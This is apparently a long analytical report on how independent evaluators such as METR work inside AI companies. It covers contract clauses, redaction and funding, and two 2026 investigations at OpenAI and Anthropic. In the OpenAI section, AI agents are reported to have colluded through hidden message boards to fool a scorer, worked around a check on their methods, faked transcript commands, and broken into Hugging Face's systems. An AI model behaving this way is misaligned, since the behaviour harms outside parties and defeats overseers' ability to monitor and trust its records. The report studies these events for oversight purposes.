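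Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto publication. This is a large improvement on a contract that requires approval, but METR may still be unable to publish everything it learns. Anthropic still considers some information too sensitive to publish, including details of compute and training, and wants evaluators to give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions instead.

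A fair clause would probably let the company object only on listed grounds, such as security, trade secrets and factual errors, and only for a fixed period, perhaps ten working days. The company would give a reason for each cut. The assessor would mark each cut and explain whether the cuts weakened her conclusions, and she could publish when the period ended. If the company and the assessor disagreed about a trade secret, a neutral expert bound by the same confidentiality rules could decide.

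### Leaving early and working elsewhere

An assessor may discover halfway through that the company won't show her what she needs. If she can't quit without breaking the contract, she may have to sign a report based on too little evidence. The company may fear that an assessor who quits will hint at a scandal that nobody can check.

When an American public company changes its auditor, it must tell investors within four business days and describe certain disagreements with the departing auditor, who then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar compromise could let an AI evaluator announce that she has withdrawn and choose a reason from a short agreed list, such as "insufficient access". The contract should also cover cancellation by the company. Otherwise, the company might be able to prevent publication by canceling after it reads an unfavorable draft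 and keeping the findings confidential.

Reuters reports that, to prevent leaks, the companies and evaluators have discussed letting company employees observe embedded teams as they work, and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Staff could be less frank in interviews if colleagues were watching. The ban is reasonable for individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, it would make comparisons like METR's report on four companies almost impossible. An organisation could instead give each company a separate team that can't see the other teams' files.

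A company might also want to stop evaluators from joining a competitor later. Many qualified people would refuse such a term, because only a few companies and nonprofits do this kind of work. California, where several leading developers are based, voids most agreements that prevent someone from taking another job. An evaluator's duty to keep trade secrets continues after they leave, which protects the company's main interest.

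An assessor's hope of being hired by the company is a greater threat to the assessment. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on the firm's audit of it within the past year. A similar waiting period would suit AI evaluators. People also move from AI companies to evaluators. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI with a complaint about its research, is now on METR's technical staff. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they probably shouldn't judge decisions they took part in.

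### Payment and independence

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money, free use of its models or both, although some decline. Payment never depends on the results, but an evaluator who wants another contract still has a reason to avoid offending the company.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funding comes from other donors and a small contract with the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of around $71 million, according to its funding update. It does accept a significant amount of free model use from the companies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations, which they could withdraw. METR's policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove.

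Anthropic has a very different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead work on testing Claude models and their safeguards (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

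In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets the financial test, because its annual revenue is about $70 billion, and it would be harder to pressure than a small evaluator with one large customer. But its subsidiary Faculty may depend on the contract much more. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint group with Anthropic to bring Claude to more of them. A damning report could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's.

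Under pooled funding, several companies would pay into a common fund and an independent body would choose the evaluators. A company could then no longer punish an evaluator for an unfavourable report by hiring someone else. Keeping the body independent of the companies that finance it is difficult when so few organisations pay for this work.

On September 18, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the conditions embedded evaluators should work under. The forum is a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, the auditing organisation that Miles Brundage founded. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), dozens of people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and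 workspaces as the company's internal assessors, along with freedom to publish, access to the board and protection from retaliation. They also want each company to admit evaluators with different perspectives and specialities.

Access to the board could help in practice, because managers can easily bury a finding about their own work. Having several evaluators also helps, since a company gains less by replacing one critic if others remain. However, the letter is not binding, and members of the coalition hope to do the work it describes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company supports embedded evaluation, but that does not mean it accepts the letter's conditions.

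The AI Evaluator Forum also has a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. METR contributed to it, according to METR's *Careers* page. Such a standard strengthens an assessor's position because she can ask for what other evaluators get rather than for a favour. AEF-1 doesn't settle the terms for embedded evaluators. In September Anthropic said no standards yet existed for what they should see or how they should report it.

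### Researchers with no contract

Most academics have no agreement with an AI company beyond the terms of service that every customer accepts. These terms typically forbid bypassing the safeguards, which researchers must do to test them. The company can close a researcher's account without going to court. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he posted images showing that its model could produce near-copies of film scenes. He published his findings in 2024 anyway, but a student whose thesis depended on one account might have stopped.

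A company can also affect research without banning anyone. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for launching Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that users couldn't see (statement quoted in Willison, 2026). It had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and release the model sooner, while visible ones had to withstand people probing them. A researcher who tested Fable 5 then might have mistaken the effect of a safeguard for a property of the model. An assessor with a contract could have asked which safeguards were on.

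In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such work. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

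Companies worry that criminals will pose as researchers to avoid a ban. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted organisations could vet applicants, or that companies could offer a proper appeal against suspensions. Outside vetting seems better, because a company that vets its own critics can refuse them.

American law gives these researchers limited help. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. The policy may not cover research on bias or flattery, and it doesn't stop a company from suing or closing a researcher's account. The EU's Code of Practice gives more protection to the independent evaluators who receive access under it. Signatories agree not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators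 follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. The company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This is a better publication right than the one in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, but it doesn't help researchers the company hasn't admitted to its programme.

### A checklist of clauses

| Clause | What an assessor should ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Written safety claims to test, and time for questions she chooses later | The company must approve every question in advance |
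| Duration | A minimum number of working days, starting when access works | The period ends on the launch date, however late access began |
| Security | Precautions that match the access, and private notes with a backup | The teams under assessment can see what she opens |
| Identity of the model | A fingerprint of the weights, and checks against the public product | The company can replace the model without telling her |
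| Confidentiality | A list of protected information, with end dates | Everything she produces is confidential, including the contract's terms |
| Review of drafts | Comments on errors and secrets within a fixed period | Publication needs written approval, with no deadline or listed grounds |
| Redaction | A reason for each cut, and the right to mark it and describe its effect | She can't reveal that the company removed anything |
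| Withdrawal | The right to leave and give a reason from an agreed list | The company can cancel after a bad draft and keep the findings secret |
| Payment | Fees set in advance, or money from an independent fund, with disclosure of both | Payment or renewal depends on the company's satisfaction |
| Other work | Limits on individuals during the assessment, and a waiting period before they join the company | A ban on the whole organisation, or on joining competitors later |
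| Reports to authorities | Freedom to take concerns to a regulator | She may disclose only what a law or court compels her to |
| Protection from retaliation | A promise not to sue her or close her accounts over good-faith work | The ordinary terms of service still apply to her tests |

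## Two outside investigations inside AI companies in 2026

METR sent staff into OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and autumn of 2026. At OpenAI, they investigated how the company's agents came to break into Hugging Face. At Anthropic, they estimated how much AI was speeding up the development of new models. Both companies had the right to redact non-public information from METR's reports, but far more of the evidence was withheld from readers in the Anthropic case.

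### Six days at OpenAI

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had contained the attack and told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack came from its models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had not known about the breach until a week after it happened. Its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test the attack came from, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

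On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI also gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

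Under the agreement, the researchers could ask seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. Six resembled questions that METR had already published for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the last one. A company might well want that question included, since a badly designed test would be partly responsible for the behaviour, but the answer was informative.

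The agreement did not cover three other topics on METR's published list: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not cover the company's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or OpenAI's plans for preventing another one.

OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The transcripts supported the end date, but the researchers could not look into the start date. OpenAI had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, and that they compromised more of the company's own systems after July 13, but the inquiry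 covered neither.

### What the researchers could see at OpenAI

The researchers worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw chain of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The team could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself.

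The outside investigators could not query the internal research model that most of the agents ran on. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out some useful experiments, such as giving the model a similar test without the features that seemed to have led it to misbehave, to see whether it still did.

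The sample of transcripts improved over the three visits. At first the researchers had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method over-represents agents that joined the attack, so the sample was a poor basis for estimating how many did. The researchers questioned the selection in their first draft and described the gaps in their second. OpenAI responded by inviting them back and providing 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier ones. It chose these by a simpler rule, taking any agent in the test whose transcript mentioned the main message board.

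To check how complete the new set was, the researchers picked 100 random messages from the board and searched for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the messages. Many transcripts lacked small pieces, so they estimated that the dataset covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Other assessors could use this check whenever a company holds two records of the same events, but it doesn't reveal events missing from both. The agents also communicated in other places, and the team relied partly on OpenAI's estimate that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal system.

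### What the inquiry found

OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, which made many of the tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and were soon working together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

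The attacking agents seem to have aimed more at learning how the scorer worked than at stealing answers. In their chains of thought, they identified the attack as outside their task but joined anyway, partly because it would help the other agents. They also worked hard to get around a check on their methods that, as far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never switched on.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, though OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity filters for the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that "primarily drove" the incident as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. This is consistent with METR's figures, but someone who read only that description might assume that no public model took part.

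The researchers also found that agents had tampered with some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had faked commands so that the record showed one action while the agent carried out another. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. Whenever an agent explained its interest in tampering, it aimed to trick the scorer, not a person. But a skilful fake might leave no trace in the transcript, and the researchers could not rule out having missed some.

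### What OpenAI removed and what stayed unanswered

The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of these in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that, apart from cuts the text points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

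The public report marks its paraphrases, so readers can tell which evidence is second-hand. Losing the original wording matters most when judging how the agents reasoned, because the exact words can change the interpretation. Some of the original passages were so garbled that the researchers weren't sure what they meant.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the team made corrections and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The researchers admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, readers could not tell from the redaction marks if the researchers had chosen milder words.

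Because time was short and most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, the team had AI agents read them and pick out passages for the researchers to check. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but one missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which may have made its behaviour look more innocent than it was.

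The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model might have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to agree to let that model read its transcripts.

The researchers don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They also had no mandate to find out whether the research model might have influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for them.

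Goyal and colleagues call this the sole external investigation of the breach. OpenAI also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike worked as an adviser to the company. OpenAI published its own technical report based partly on what METR and Redwood had found. The three researchers did not see the report in advance or check its claims, so they can't vouch for the parts on monitoring, security failures and repairs.

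### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improving at least twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the work, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

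According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the true speedup was a factor of 1.2 or 2.2. METR examined the company's reasoning in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), both published on November 5.

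The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

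Anthropic showed METR an unusual range of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from pre-training and later training, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw staffing figures and employee surveys.

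Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it audited Anthropic's records and had to rely on the company's own measurements of those models.

### The estimate of 1.9

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025:

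acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR's best estimate of the acceleration was 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 up to 2.8. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year, they would now rise by about 19.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and ignores the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An acceleration of 1.1 would be minor, but METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

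When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later pace look more impressive.

The newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump and then continued at its old pace. The newer models make that argument much harder to defend. METR could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones because Anthropic told it when each model had become available to most employees. An outsider with only launch dates and public scores could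 not have done this analysis.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this on more than the benchmark scores, and a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They also don't know how far the gains extend to open-ended work, where results are hard to grade. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the doubling without these qualifications.

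### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup, but it is much less sure what did. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration as tentative. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

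Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs that this might change.

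In informal polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report, shows how staff could be 12 times faster while the company improves its models only twice as fast.

In Cotra's model, a system's overall capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires better methods to contribute three, so researchers must improve their methods three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a factor of two to three.

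Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their work and their experiments matter about equally:

speed of improving methods ∝ √(researchers' work × compute for experiments)

If the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the speed takes 2² = 4 times as much work, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. A faster pace also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10.

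That is close to the 12 in the polls, but the agreement depends heavily on using the square root. If the exponent on researchers' work were two-thirds instead of one-half, tripling the speed would take only about five times as much work. The calculation makes the staff's answers more believable but doesn't show that they are right.

Cotra concludes from the public evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. The two positions are close, but to choose between them, readers would need to know why METR gives AI most of the credit, and Cotra says Anthropic had those reasons removed.

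### What a reader can check in the Anthropic report

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

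METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's summary of the second group includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Set against the main conclusions, the redactions leave a reader in this position:

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can examine | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
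| Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The trend, the interval and the results under other assumptions | Anthropic's measurements of its unreleased models |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | The benchmark analysis, which also allows a much smaller figure | METR's reading of the intermediate measures and algorithmic progress |
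| AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration | Remarks from interviews and the staff polls | METR's main reasons for the figure |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | Very little beyond the conclusion itself | METR's analysis of bottlenecks and forecasts |

Only the benchmark result is open to much independent criticism. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be so, but readers can't tell how much stronger that case is. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second expert would be most useful.

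Anthropic said it had made the cuts to protect secrets that other developers could use to speed up their own work. Brinsa quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish giving a similar reason and calling the details commercially sensitive. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check.

This is a strong reason not to reveal which research methods worked. It also applies to bottlenecks, because a rival who knew what was slowing Anthropic down could avoid the same problem. It is weaker for a forecast of a future model's scores, which wouldn't tell anyone how to build the model. Such a forecast might also have interested investors, because METR's report appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but Anthropic did not give this as a reason for withholding it.

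In October, Anthropic had said its aim was for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. By that standard the assessment went fairly well. But the public still understood less than METR did, and METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

There is some reason to trust that judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence apparently changed their minds. But METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

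METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part of the work before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic had published figures in September on how it divides its compute, so readers may have lost an independent check on some of them. The assessment also gives no separate acceleration figures for the stages of training. Anthropic's models now score so well on many benchmarks that those benchmarks may soon be of little use for measuring progress.

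### Why the two investigations fell short in different ways

METR had about 138 working days at Anthropic (two and a half people for eleven weeks), compared with 18 in the other investigation (three researchers for six days).

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Research acceleration at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the work | Agents broke into another company's systems | AI might have doubled the pace of development |
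| Published | August 26, 2026 | November 5, 2026 |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, nine researchers | Internal scores and training data, surveys, about fifteen interviews |
| Main finding | About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool a scorer | Models are improving about twice as fast, with wide uncertainty |
| Limits from time | AI agents did most of the reading | Less serious |
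| Limits from scope | Seven questions and fixed dates; nothing on training, safeguards or repairs | Anthropic dropped the check on how it divides compute |
| Limits from access | No use of the main model; no direct search of OpenAI's systems | No use of unreleased models; Anthropic could refuse requests |
| Limits from redaction | Thirty raw passages of reasoning; missing context about the main model | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

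The most serious limit on the OpenAI investigation was its scope. The agreement let the researchers reconstruct what had happened but excluded most of what a reader would need to judge whether it could happen again. Bot Mutiny reports other work that fills part of that gap. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, as it existed up to July 21, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

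More time would also have helped at OpenAI, because people could have read more of the transcripts themselves. Another eleven weeks at Anthropic would probably have made METR more certain but given readers little more to examine.

The lack of access to models also mattered more at OpenAI, because finding out why a model misbehaved requires experimenting on it. A rate of progress is measured from records kept over several years, and brief access to the newest model would reveal little about it, although METR could have repeated some of the benchmark tests to check Anthropic's scores.

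The redactions may have differed as much because of the questions being investigated as because of the companies. The transcripts from OpenAI mostly recorded how agents cheated on a test, and Hugging Face had already made the attack public. METR's evidence from Anthropic described how a leading company improves its models, which would be very valuable information to competitors. If so, future investigations of accidents will probably give readers more evidence to check than investigations of how companies do their research.

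METR could not have forced either company to publish more. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report at all. He wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

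## Judging a report with evidence removed

Most people will see only the public version of a safety report. They can learn to read it more critically by studying cases where an outside reviewer saw more. METR published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In four, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low, but its opinion of the evidence ranged from fairly good to inadequate.

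### Redactions that METR accepted

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) cut text from the public version that would help people misuse AI, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public.

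Anthropic gave METR its report with and without the cuts and asked METR to comment publicly on them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers what kind of information was missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were good, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the company.

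METR found the redactions fairly small and, on balance, justified. They concerned how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the progress of some internal research. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers can judge the unmarked sections as they stand without wondering what is missing from them.

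A redaction mark alone may reveal very little. Anthropic lists one item in the table of contents of a later risk report only as "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Readers can see that an appendix is missing but not what it covers, so they need a reviewer to describe its subject.

METR did this for the only 2025 redactions that mattered to its own assessment. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. (Effective compute is the computation a developer would have needed to get the same performance with a fixed set of methods, so it also counts improvements in method.) The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. These details helped show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor and that the report's conclusions also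 applied to Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. Readers can't see the estimate, which METR could not directly verify, but they know which claims depend on it.

METR's questions also exposed a mistake that nobody could have found in the public version. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

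The correction matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them out of its reasoning without giving them up. METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about this possibility, which slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion.

METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's answers. It tried to test the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By the time of publication it had interviewed only one, who did not substantially contradict the company. One interview is weak evidence, but because METR gave the number, readers can discount it. METR also disclosed that an earlier draft of its review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with three and nine in the final version. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, so the published report looks better than the one Anthropic first sent out for review.

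### Sound conclusions with weak support

METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main concern was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests and behaved better during them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more.

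METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. A reviewer who publishes after a launch can agree that the model turned out to be safe without agreeing that the company had good enough evidence beforehand.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but called the evidence for it inadequate. On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Information from after the launch persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

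Anthropic's case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Its own earlier research had also shown that people are bad at answering such surveys accurately.

A simple calculation shows the problem with the sample. Suppose one in six of a company's employees believes that a model can do a certain job, and the company asks 16 employees at random. The chance that none of the 16 says so is:

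(5/6)^16 = 5%

Even a unanimous "no" would therefore leave room for a sizeable minority who disagree, and a company's volunteers are rarely a random sample.

Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a negative. That answer was only 6% of the sample, and correcting the mistake would not have made the argument succeed or fail. But the mistake favoured the company's conclusion, and someone who saw only the summary of the results could not have noticed it.

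METR had another objection that turned out to be important. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could speed research up a great deal before then.

Anthropic revised both of its 2026 reports during METR's reviews, and METR reviewed the old and new texts separately. METR recommends reading its reviews of the original versions, which is good advice because the originals show what Anthropic considered good enough before an outsider criticised them. Readers should also check whether the reviewer examined the omissions. In the May review, METR did not consider whether Anthropic had been right to leave out its non-public evidence, so the lack of a complaint doesn't mean METR approved.

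### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026 and covered its models as of July 15. One of them, Model 2, appeared to be more powerful than anything the company sold, and Anthropic did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

METR reviewed two sections of the report, with very different amounts of access. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. METR had less information for this review than for the other four, yet a reader who judged reviews by how much the company had cut might think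 it the best.

METR wrote the November review, which covered automated research, alongside its eleven-week assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. By then METR had read the private version of the report and could compare it with the public one.

In the public version, as quoted by Brinsa, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much quicker, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) gives the same account. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

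METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. (This is separate from the benchmark estimate of 1.9 in METR's longer assessment.) METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic can defend the public sentence, because its best estimate was below two and it had some reason to think the true figure was lower still. But readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was about it. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Someone who expected that could have read "not yet by a factor of 2" and seen no reason to change their forecast.

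A true sentence can mislead. For example, a company that thinks there is a 55% chance its speedup is below two and a 45% chance it is above could truthfully write either "We are probably not yet twice as fast" or "We may well be twice as fast already." These would leave readers with opposite impressions. The company could convey both possibilities in a sentence of about the same length by writing "We are about twice as fast, probably slightly less."

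Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at two. The public sentence suggested that Anthropic had not reached it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

The figures behind the estimate may have deserved protection, because they could have helped other developers. The private sentence of doubt probably would not have helped them, since it describes the company's confidence, not its methods, so the company could have published it while still withholding the figures.

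According to thezvi, Anthropic's arguments elsewhere in the same report suggested that the risk from misaligned models was very low, but the company published a rating of "low" because it had become less certain. Axios reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

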